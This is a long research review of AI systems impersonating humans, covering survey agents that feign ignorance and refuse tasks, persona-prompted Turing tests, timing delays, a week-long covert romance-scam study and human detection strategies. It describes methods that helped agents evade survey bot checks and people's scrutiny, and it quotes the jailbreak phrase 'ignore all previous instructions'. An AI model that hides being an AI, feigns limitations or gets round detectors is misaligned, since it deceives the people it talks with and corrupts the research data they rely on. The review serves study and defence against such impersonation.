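Some survey researchers try to expose AI systems with *reverse shibboleths*, tasks that are easy for an AI system and hard for nearly all people. Westwood asked an AI agent to write code in the programming language Fortran, quote the US Constitution exactly, translate text into Mandarin, solve an integral, answer an anatomy question, and give the weather in Chicago in 1978. The agent declined 97.7% of the time. It always declined the Fortran and Constitution tasks, and it declined the integral least often, in 88.3% of cases. The attempts came mostly from personas with postgraduate degrees.

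These are feigned limitations in the strict sense, because o4-mini can write Fortran. The 97.7% figure is flattering, though, because Westwood had already tuned the prompt on this kind of test. Westwood revised it repeatedly while testing it on open-ended questions and questions meant to detect superhuman ability, and only then fixed it for all the other experiments.

Refusing to answer is also the easiest way to hide knowledge, because "I don't know" contains no mistake to examine. But it works only for questions that hardly anyone can answer. Most Americans know some of the 50 state capitals, so a convincing persona has to name some and miss others. Westwood's agent named 74.8% of them correctly overall, with 30.0% for personas with less than a high school education and 95.5% for postgraduates. Across all personas, it named the capital of the persona's own state correctly 90.7% of the time.

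Westwood calls the overall score unrealistically high for a typical person and a possible giveaway. The advantage on the home state resembles a human pattern, since people remember places they have lived. The gap between education levels is harder to judge without human scores. People with the same schooling differ a great deal, and some who left school early are very good at geography.

The agent also passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, making 10 errors across 20 questions that it answered 300 times each. For example, a check might tell respondents to pick a particular option or ask about a passage they have just read. Researchers designed most of these checks to catch inattention, which is common among real respondents. It would be very unusual for 300 people to make almost no mistakes between them, though a single perfect score wouldn't be suspicious.

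Westwood calculated that adding between 10 and 52 agents told to favor one candidate would have changed who was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. With so few agents, each one only has to look plausible by itself. The calculation assumes that the agents have already got into the poll.

Ignorance also helps a machine pass as human in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat with a person and an AI system at the same time and say which was the human. The persona prompt for the models described a rather introverted 19-year-old who doesn't know a lot about the world and doesn't pretend to. Interrogators who said they had picked a witness because it didn't know something "any AI should know", or had made an error, were right more often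 than most. Not knowing something was therefore still a fairly good sign of a real person, even though at least some of the models had been instructed to show a lack of knowledge.

### Survey researchers' replies to Westwood

Andrew Gordon works for Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon points out that Westwood's agent was still recognizable as AI because it knew too many state capitals and refused certain tasks with suspicious consistency. Westwood could also adjust the prompt before the real test, while a fraudster facing an unfamiliar survey could not. Gordon's main objection is that nobody compared the agent with people, so "human-like" meant only that it fitted Westwood's idea of a human. Westwood concedes in the paper that this comparison is missing, and claims only that the agent's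 answers are plausible enough to pass existing quality checks.

In *Reply to Westwood*, a letter that Gordon also signed, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than lasting on a panel, a standing pool of respondents who take surveys repeatedly. Panel companies keep records of each member's past behavior and devices. An impersonator would have to pose as the same person for months, with the same limits and gaps in knowledge each time. This is a real difficulty that Westwood didn't test. The letter's complaint that the withheld code makes the findings impossible to check is weaker, because Westwood says that the code for generating and analysing the answers is available and that only the scripts for submitting them to a survey website are withheld.

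In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 tests for AI agents into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person and to several kinds of agent. On some of the tests, more than 16% of the people failed, which makes those tests useless for finding machines. Five tests worked well, with fewer than 2% of people but over 40% of ordinary commercial agents failing each one.

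One of the five tests was a reverse shibboleth with several parts, so feigned ignorance was less reliable here than in Westwood's experiment. The researchers also took Westwood's prompt and added advice on getting past their kinds of test. Autonomous agents given this prompt still failed at least one of the five tests every time. But the typing test, which looked for unusual pasting and for keystrokes that were too fast, too even or too few, caught all of them by itself. The perfect detection rate therefore reflects how the agents typed more than what they pretended not to know.

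The researchers also let one expert see all the tests and practice on the survey while building an agent. None of the tests the finished agent attempted ever detected it, though it skipped one to respect the browser's terms of use. It still differed from people in speed, taking an average of 22.5 minutes compared with their 8.2, and it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. An agent can evidently copy the limits that a survey tests if its developer knows what they are.

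### Memory and reaction time

Psychologists have measured memory and reaction speed in thousands of experiments, so developers can train a model on the records. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model called Centaur. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes how Binz's team further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. The team had rewritten each participant's session as plain text, with the instructions and what the participant saw and chose, and Centaur learned to predict the choices.

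Centaur predicted people's behavior very well. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique of the model, reports that it beat existing cognitive models (equations or programs that psychologists write to explain a particular kind of behavior) in 159 of the 160 experiments. The critique also argues that Centaur has none of the basic constraints of a human mind and behaves in "wildly implausible" ways after simple changes to an experiment. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested the model and found its short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's, according to the university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. They found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and that it could give a reaction time of 1 millisecond.

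Both results follow from the way language models work. The digits stay in the text the model is reading, and it can refer back to any of them, so they don't fade as they do for a person. To forget like a person, a model has to learn from examples when people forget, and imitate them. A reaction time is only a number for the model to write down. It can write "1 millisecond" as easily as "300 milliseconds", and only what it has learned about people makes the second more likely.

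In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested how Centaur responds to changed instructions, using the four tasks on which it had matched people best. In one of these, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens and press one key to accept a tree and another to reject it. The researchers altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized cognitive models did in all four tasks.
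- They replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever else the text said. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all four tasks again, when obeying the order would have made its predictions much worse.
- They removed everything except the sequence of key presses. Centaur still did better than the cognitive models in two of the four tasks.

Centaur always predicted best with the original text, so it made some use of that text. But Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat the last choice or switch.

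The instruction to press J would be a fair test of an impersonator, because most people would follow it. It is less fair to Centaur, which had to predict choices that people had already made. The record showed a participant who kept pressing other keys, so it was reasonable to predict that this participant would continue to do so.

Da Pelo and colleagues raise a different objection, that matching people's choices doesn't show that a model reaches them as people do. They gave other language models only a description of one well-known learning task, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. How a model reaches its choices matters for impersonation only when someone asks for something the training data didn't cover, such as repeating a list of 256 digits.

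### Typing and thinking time

Chatbots in conversation usually get their slowness from a separate rule, because the model itself can write a reply almost at once. Jones and Bergen published the rule they used in their Turing test. For each message, the software waited for this number of seconds before sending it:

1 + N(0.3, 0.03) × (characters in the reply) + N(0.03, 0.003) × (characters in the message before it) + Γ(2.5, 0.25)

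N(0.3, 0.03) is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Γ stands for a gamma distribution, which mostly gives small numbers and now and then a much larger one. If 0.25 is its scale, its average is 2.5 × 0.25, or about 0.6. For a 30-character reply to a 60-character message, the average wait is made up as follows:

- Minimum delay: 1 second.
- Typing the reply: 30 × 0.3 = 9 seconds.
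- Reading the other person's message: 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 seconds.
- Thinking: about 0.6 seconds.

The total is about 12.4 seconds and typically varies randomly by about a second either way. Typing one character every 0.3 seconds is about 40 words a minute, which is ordinary for a person.

The rule also encourages short replies. A 300-character message, the longest the game allowed, would take over a minute and a half to arrive in a five-minute game. The prompt told the models about the delay and asked them to keep most messages under 30 characters. Short messages suit a teenager who doesn't say much, and they leave less room for showing off knowledge.

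The rule draws the thinking time from the same distribution however hard the question is. Suppose an interrogator types "Add 34957 to 70764", which is 18 characters, and the model answers with Turing's wrong sum, 105621. The average wait is 1 + 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.6, or about 4 seconds. Turing's witness took 30 seconds, so the model's wrong answer would look human but arrive too quickly. The chess program Allie could learn human thinking times because Lichess records the time of every move. Ordinary chats don't include a record of how long people thought about each question.

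Survey agents vary widely in how long they spend on each answer. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents take the same survey 40 times each and compared them with 3,242 Americans. The survey asked for five words or short phrases that come to mind on hearing "artificial intelligence", each in its own box. The table gives the median seconds that six of the agents spent on each box.

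| Agent | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 3.04 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 3.18 | 2.97 |
| GPT-4o | 3.37 | 3.15 | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.25 |
| Browser Use | 0.43 | 0.39 | 3.01 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity Comet | 22.92 | 5.27 | 3.75 | 3.50 | 5.56 |
| GPT Agent | 35.42 | 6.94 | 6.44 | 8.15 | 6.63 |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 6.09 |

Nobody can think of a word and type it in a tenth of a second, as Manus appeared to do. Three seconds is believable for any one box. But people would hardly take the same three seconds for the fifth association as for the first, since the obvious ones come first and the rest take some thought. (These are medians over 40 runs, so single runs may have been less regular.)

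Rilla and colleagues found that small, freely available models such as Ministral came closer to human response times than the larger commercial agents did. Nobody had designed these models to match human timing, so they may just have been slow by about the right amount. Every agent's open-text answers were much further from the human average than its response times were. The size of that gap may partly reflect how it was measured, because the researchers turned each text into a long list of numbers and added up the differences, while a response time is a single number. Unless they corrected for this, text would come out further away even if no single number in the list differed by much.

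### Too accurate, too consistent and too diligent

Language models can fail to imitate human participants because their answers are too accurate. In 2023, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had models play the participants in several classic experiments. One tested the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's guesses is often close to the truth even when most of the guesses are far off. The larger models failed to reproduce it because their simulated people gave correct answers instead of guessing. The researchers called this "hyper-accuracy distortion". If someone asks 100 people for the melting point of aluminium, most will guess, and their guesses will range over hundreds of degrees. A simulated crowd that mostly answers 660 °C doesn't reproduce the ignorance that the experiment depends on.

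Newer AI systems still tend to outperform people unless told otherwise. Gordon and colleagues surveyed about 4,800 people through 12 recruitment companies, and an in-house detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of the responses as probably not human. At a 13th source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16% of 400. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the researchers then ran three AI chatbots on the same survey, and the chatbots did better than the human participants on nearly every measure. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so Gordon thinks they came from older, scripted bots. That inference is reasonable only if the chatbots in circulation don't perform below their ability.

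Westwood's agent had instructions to seem limited, but its personas' answers were still more consistent and predictable than real people's. On a questionnaire about how much someone enjoys thinking, it scored 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 for internal consistency, which leaves almost no room for the contradictory answers that people give to similar questions. No persona under 30 owned a home, and 94.3% of those over 65 did. The model seems to have given the most likely answer for each age and left out exceptions, such as the many Americans who own a home at 25.

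The personas also reacted to an experiment more strongly than people did. Westwood repeated a study in which some participants read about a possible US attack on a democracy and others about an attack on a non-democracy. In an earlier version with human participants, 41% supported attacking the democracy and 50% the non-democracy. The agent's figures were 23% and 57%, a gap of 34 points rather than 9. In over 84% of trials, the agent could also say what the researchers were trying to show. People taking a survey often don't notice or care what it is for, and a faithful copy would behave the same way.

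On a scale that measures people's desire for chaos, the agent never agreed with two of the statements, although some people do. Westwood suspects that safety training was partly responsible, and says that a simple edit to the prompt fixed the mismatch. Westwood left the edit out of the experiment to avoid tuning the agent to its own results.

Agents also tend to put in more effort than the people they imitate. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had an agent copy individual respondents to three surveys from before 2020, when hardly anyone could have used a language model to answer. A model first described each person based on their real answers, covering their English, their mood, how seriously they took the survey and how long their answers usually were. The agent then used the description to fill in the survey and decided for itself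 what to skip.

The agents' individual answers often looked just like a person's, but the differences were plain across a whole survey. In a survey about mental health in the technology industry, people typically answered 2 of the open questions, while the agents answered 10. In a survey of PhD students, a person's shortest answer was typically 2 words and an agent's was 6. The human answers also varied about twice as much in length. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) likewise reports that the survey answers its researchers suspected came from language models were longer and more detailed than the rest.

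A prompt can reduce some of these differences. Wang and colleagues combined four such differences into a score, which ranked a randomly chosen agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person about 82% of the time (chance would be 50%). When they told the agent to skip questions as its person would and to keep its answers short, the figure dropped to 66%. So the agent could act lazier when told to, but a description of a lazy person was not enough to make it do so.

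### Copying how one person thinks

Teachers in training could practice on a simulated pupil who can't borrow in subtraction, but only if the pupil's mistakes have a cause that the teacher can find and continue until an explanation deals with that cause. A model that can subtract has to keep track of what its pupil has and hasn't understood, and avoid using the rest of what it has learned. Equations like the ones Cheng and colleagues gave their simulated jurors help with part of this, since one fixed rule can produce a whole series of related errors. But someone has to know the rule first, and nobody has worked it out for most individuals.

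*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model can work out such habits from what a person has written. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers, gave several models a researcher's earlier work, and asked them to reason as that researcher would about a problem from the researcher's latest topic. Another language model graded how well the results matched the researcher's real reasoning and habits of thought, on a scale from 1 to 5.

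The earlier papers helped surprisingly little. Llama 3.1 was graded on whether it started from the same assumptions as the researcher. It scored 3.03 with no information about the person, 3.02 with the person's earlier papers, and 2.74 with someone else's. Papers by the same researcher on the new topic raised the score to 3.55. The model could evidently borrow from closely related work, but it gained little from seeing how the person had thought about other things. However, published papers usually leave out the false starts and mistakes that would reveal most about a person's limits. The grader was also a language model, and may have missed similarities that a colleague would recognize.

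### Errors that people don't make

An impersonator must also avoid mistakes that are typical of machines. The survey by Rilla and colleagues included a picture that resembles a well-known optical illusion but isn't one. In such a picture, two lines might look different in length because they are. People generally trust their eyes, but a model may mistake the picture for the famous illusion and answer that the lines are the same length. One of the nine agents, Qwen 3 Coder, got this item wrong in 43% of its runs, and three others did so in 18% to 25%.

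The agents also reacted to things that no person could see. The survey page contained an invisible checkbox asking respondents to confirm they had read the instructions. All nine agents ticked it at least once, and Browser Use ticked it every time. Many agents read the code behind a web page as well as, or instead of, looking at the page, so they could detect this box like any other. An agent that detects the box can feign ignorance of it only if it realizes that people don't see it.

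## What happens when people try to tell humans from AI in conversation

An AI system that copies people imperfectly can still pass as a person if nobody notices the imperfections. Premise 2 is that people often don't notice. The direct way to test this is to let people chat with humans and machines and guess which is which.

Early tests with language models gave each judge a single partner. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes Human or Not?, a 2023 online game with over 1.5 million players. Each chat lasted two minutes, and the developers had given the bots backstories, slang and intentional mistakes. Players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when their partner was a bot. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen report that judges in their own earlier two-party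 tests mistook GPT-4 with a persona prompt for a human in 54% of chats in 2024, and later mistook GPT-4o for one in 77%.

In a two-party test, a judge who calls every fluent partner human will let every fluent machine pass. A three-party game is harder for the machine because the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human and can compare them. In other researchers' three-party tests with older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

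### Three-party games with GPT-4.5, LLaMa and GPT-5

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with two witnesses at once on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which witness was human, how sure they were, and why. The final data covered 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

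The machine witnesses were three language models and ELIZA, the imitation psychotherapist from the 1960s. Some models had the persona prompt describing an introverted 19-year-old. Others had only a minimal prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator they were human, and gave them recent news and some details about the game. The table gives the win rates, including those from a later round of 15-minute games.

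| Machine witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | not tested |

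With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73% of the five-minute games across both groups, and LLaMa won 56%. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa won 38%.

A machine passes this test if interrogators do no better than guessing. Bored interrogators clicking at random would produce the same result, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a weak program, as a check. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human in only 23% of its five-minute games, so most of them were trying and could tell it from a person.

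GPT-4.5's result is the firmest because its win rate was well above 50% in both groups. LLaMa's is less certain because its 45% win rate among students comes from 108 games, which is too few to distinguish it from 50% or to rule out a true rate below 40%.

Interrogators picked GPT-4o with the minimal prompt as the human in 21% of its games, no better than ELIZA, a program about sixty years old. Some chose ELIZA because it didn't behave like a modern assistant. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". The politeness that developers train into assistants can evidently make them seem less human in this test.

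Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games that all lasted the full 15 minutes. They recruited 205 new people from Prolific, who played 396 games, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. It won 59% of its games, slightly more than chance would explain.

The drop from 76% to 59% may not be due to longer games, because the model changed too. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a better comparison because both played games of each length against people from Prolific. Their win rates were 9 and 11 percentage points lower in the longer games. Each drop could be due to chance, but both are consistent with the extra time helping interrogators a little. Even with that time, interrogators couldn't reliably tell LLaMa from a person.

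### Who has to write the persona

The models did much better with a persona prompt, so one could object that the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions. ELIZA also follows rules that a person wrote, and a language model with no instructions would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behavior into a model, which would then need no prompt.

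This is a good answer if the worry is people using AI to impersonate humans, because they can write a prompt too. It is less reassuring about what a model can do by itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen distinguishes being able to appear human from being able to "figure out what it would take" to do so, and suggests that the models are better at the first. With the minimal prompt, the models had the goal of seeming human but mostly didn't find a way to do it.

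A newer model did work out which human limitations to fake when researchers asked for its help. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a three-party test run in Finnish in May 2026. The researchers described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model convincing as a human. Its prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who is used to typing quickly on a phone. The character should sometimes forget details, answer evasively and change their mind slightly, and should avoid lists and "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". If asked, the character should claim to be human. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's.

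They expected the model to fail, partly because Finnish is rare in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language, but it passed. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right in the end, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

This only partly closes Bergen's gap. The model wrote its instructions in a separate step before the game, and the researchers didn't test it without them, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have been as convincing with a minimal prompt. It may also have learned from published descriptions of earlier Turing tests.

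The result is also less certain than those from San Diego. It rests on 33 decided verdicts, so the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about one third to two thirds. The study didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to test whether the judges could spot a machine at all. Matching the length of the answers removed a clue that might have helped them.

### Questions people ask and clues they trust

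Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute San Diego games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%. In 19%, they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, although Turing had expected interrogators to ask about arithmetic, chess and poetry.

Interrogators who said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, were among the most accurate. So were those who tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". A person would probably be puzzled by such a message, while a model might obey it or carry on too smoothly. Jones and Bergen caution that these interrogators may just have been better at the game in general. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. A model can answer them without having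 had the experiences because it has read many descriptions of them.

People outside a Turing test seem even less likely to use the methods that worked best. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries the last part of a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. The replies fell into these groups:

- 37% didn't really probe. Some of these people tried to check the facts of the situation or ended the conversation.
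- 31% asked directly, for example "Are you human or an AI chatbot?"
- 18% asked about the other party's life, for example whether they were married.
- 11% asked for something that would be hard for an AI, such as a video call.
- 3% tried a jailbreak or another known weakness of AI systems.

People were less likely to ask directly when the scenario involved online dating, probably because the question could offend a real match. The scenarios were imagined, and people might act differently in real ones. In a survey of 503 people in Britain for the same project, 63% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, usually in customer service.

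At the end of each San Diego game, interrogators gave a reason for their verdict. Most often it concerned writing style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%). As mentioned earlier, a witness's ignorance was a more reliable sign of a human than most. The reason is that a clue helps only if people show it more often than machines do. Suppose that an interrogator asks something obscure, and that 40% of people but only 20% of models with a persona admit that they don't know (these percentages are invented). Sometimes exactly one of the two witnesses will admit it:

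- The human admits it and the model answers in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of games.
- The model admits it and the human answers in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of games.

An interrogator in these games who picks the witness who admits ignorance as the human will be right in 32 of 44 cases, or 73%. A model could remove this clue by admitting ignorance as often as people do. But if a prompt only describes someone who doesn't know much, the model still has to decide whether that person would know the answer to each question.

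If machines show a clue more often than people do, a judge who treats it as a sign of a human will do worse than chance. In 23 judgments in Finland, the judge cited colloquial language as evidence of a human. Two were right, 6 were undecided and 15 were wrong, because the model usually wrote the more colloquial answer. In one game, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness's advice included buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the other witness as human, citing a missing comma and a casual verb form. Segersven and Henttonen give this game as an example of the misleading strategy.

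They sorted all 178 judgments by what the judge mainly relied on. The score in the table is the number of right judgments minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, so guessing gives 0 and perfect judgment gives 1.

| What the judge relied on | Judgments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a personal self | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language and style | 58 | −0.35 |
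| Supposed abilities and weaknesses of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| Knowledge that comes from having a body and being somewhere | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

In earlier Finnish experiments, people pretended to belong to a group they weren't part of, and judges who went by language caught them most reliably. Language is a less useful clue with AI, because a language model can write like an insider, which few human outsiders can do. A model may have more trouble describing an insider's experiences. Segersven and Henttonen mention a test with rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

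### How a machine can seem more human than people do

Jones and Bergen point out that interrogators compare a witness with their own ideas of how people and AI systems behave, and those ideas can be wrong. An AI can therefore seem more human than a real person. Many real people write in full sentences or answer politely, which fits most people's idea of an AI better than a slangy, reticent teenager does. Even if both witnesses were real people, one would often seem more human than the other. Jones and Bergen suggest that their human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

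Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, found the same effect among people who only read the conversations. They gave 50 people transcripts from two-party games and asked whether each witness was human. The readers judged real people to be human 73% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o with a prompt asking for informal writing and spelling mistakes. The paper also prints two of the conversations in which the judge was completely certain but wrong. One judge took a real person for an AI, partly because the person had mentioned bringing chips and guacamole to a dinner with friends. The other took GPT-4o for a human because it wrote "hbu" and "prob".

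The readers were right 60% of the time overall, and the interrogators who had held the conversations were right 64% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Being able to ask their own questions gave the interrogators little advantage, perhaps because they used that ability poorly.

A win rate of 73% also means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people, because the interrogators who faced it would have been right 73% of the time if they had all reversed their verdicts. The conversations contained usable evidence, but the interrogators interpreted it backwards. They couldn't discover this during the experiment because nobody told them after each round whether they were right. Practice with feedback might therefore help, but only until someone rewrites the persona.

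### A week of messages with people who suspect nothing

Everyone in these tests knew that a machine was taking part. Outside a test, people usually get no such warning, and a conversation may continue for days. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested people under these conditions. The researchers told volunteers that they were studying how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained person. The other, without the volunteers' knowledge, was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, 22 finished.

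The researchers built the agent to hide several of a machine's advantages. It split long replies into short bursts, added small typos, waited before answering, and went offline at night. It also restarted conversations after a long silence, since a chatbot that only replies would seem odd.

Some volunteers had moments of doubt, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked directly and accepted the explanation that the partner was typing between work projects. The agent also made real mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice. It passed these off as human lapses with excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today", and the volunteers believed it.

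At the end, the researchers revealed that one of the partners had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 volunteers answered correctly. The researchers put this down to hindsight bias, the tendency to find something obvious once you know the answer. It may explain why the signs seemed clear afterwards, but it doesn't explain why the volunteers were right, because the researchers hadn't told them which partner was the AI. If the volunteers had been guessing, 20 or more would have been right in only about one in 16,000 such experiments. The week of messages evidently contained plenty of evidence, which the volunteers could use once they had a reason to look for it.

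This weakens premise 2 for long conversations with people who are on their guard, at least for models from that period, but it supports the premise for other people better than any of the timed games do. The volunteers were few and mostly from a university, and they had agreed to keep chatting every day, whereas a stranger can stop replying.

### Judges who know more

The interrogators in San Diego were ordinary people with little at stake if they were wrong. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests recruit experts in AI or psychology and reward accuracy. Their data give little reason to expect that general familiarity with AI is enough, since neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made interrogators consistently more accurate.

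Di Maio and colleagues come closer to testing experts, since 13 of their 17 participants worked or studied in computing. Groups of four, made up of people and language models, chatted for three minutes and then tried to name the humans. The people were 72% accurate, but this reflects the weakness of the models more than the value of expertise. The models were small and freely available, and they differed from people in obvious ways. Human messages averaged 5.3 words, and the models' messages were more than three times as long. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes.

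Knowing the person the machine claims to be could help more. The San Diego students did better than the Prolific participants against every system, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus slang and places to eat. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a system imitated one of the paper's authors using ten years of that author's messages. The judges, 20 of the author's friends and colleagues, had up to ten minutes to decide which of two partners was the author.

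The judges chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system played against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, they chose the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. With only 20 rounds, the judges' true rate of picking the author over the system could be from about 43% to 82%.

The rules also favored the impersonator. The researchers set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that players wouldn't make the game trivial by asking the kind of question a suspicious friend would ask, like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" Wellyanto and colleagues also report on a separate project that used a decade of one volunteer's private messages. Its imitations failed to fool people who knew the volunteer but did far better with strangers.

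### Group discussions, voices and video

Most people on social media read conversations without joining in. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people a post from the discussion site Reddit with two discussions of it side by side. One discussion was real, and the other was written by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B playing all the users, with the same number of comments and roughly the same length. The researchers gave the models no personas and only asked them to write like Reddit users.

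Across 1,205 judgments, the 203 readers failed to identify the real discussion 39% of the time. The error rate was 44% when Llama had written the fake and 34% when GPT-4o had. Bouleimen and colleagues note that 39% is above the 30% error rate Turing forecast. But Turing's figure was well below the rate that perfect imitation would produce, and the readers could tell the discussions apart to some extent. Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge.

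The researchers also asked readers which clues had helped, and analysed the answers of the 58 who had been right at least 80% of the time. These readers mentioned a lack of sarcasm or humor, overly formal writing, and too much agreement. The clues are plausible, but many of these readers may have been lucky, because each judged only about six pairs. If all 203 readers had had the same 61% chance of being right on each pair, around 50 of them would still have scored that well.

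Machines have done much worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply aloud, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recorded 28 people talking with these systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds, and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. None of the systems passed. Listeners judged them human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers in English and 70% in Chinese.

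The systems were harder to detect in these recordings than they would have been in a live call, because the researchers removed dialogues in which a system revealed what it was and evened out the pauses between speakers. The systems mostly kept track of what had been said and stayed on topic, but their voices were recognizably artificial, with regular rhythm, misplaced stress, and few hesitations or audible breaths. Experience with AI helped listeners, unlike in the San Diego chats. Those who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. The researchers collected these judgments by September 2025, so newer voice systems may do better.

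On video, an AI also needs a convincing face. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) paired 200 people with AI agents that had a moving face and a synthetic voice and were instructed to present themselves as human. The participants weren't told in advance that they would be talking to an AI. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realized it within 10 seconds, and only 1% said they never had. These results may somewhat overstate detection, because the researchers revealed that the partner was an AI when they asked how long participants had taken to realize it. The agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to start replying, while people usually take about a quarter of a second.

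Participants most often mentioned unnatural movement, tone of voice and facial expressions. They were much less critical of what the agents said, and the conversation received more "very realistic" ratings than the picture or the sound. So with systems like these, the people in *RealityTest* who would have asked for a video call would probably have learned more from a few seconds of video than from any question they could type.

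## Why impersonation is hard to detect

A judge can fail to recognize a machine because nothing in its messages sets them apart from a person's. Either a person or a language model could have written "ok, see you at 8", for example. A judge can also overlook or misread evidence that is there, as happened when the San Diego interrogators misread clues that could have exposed GPT-4.5.

Premise 2 is much more secure if the text contains no evidence than if judges miss it, because practice or better software can help judges only when there is evidence to find.

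### Missing information and missed information

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026, *Beyond pass or fail*) designed an experiment to separate the two. They used short stories about deception, irony and misunderstandings, each with a question about what a character was thinking or doing. They collected answers from people, from GPT-4 and later from GPT-5, and kept only the correct ones so that judges couldn't use faulty reasoning as a clue. Then 3,824 people each read one story and two answers to its question, one from a person and one from a model. Half were asked to identify the human's answer and half the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each on the pairs that contained its own answers.

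To measure how much the answers differed from people's, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. It distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's with 98.3% balanced accuracy and GPT-5's with 92.5%, where chance is 50%. GPT-5 wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, but its answers still contained plenty of evidence that a model had written them.

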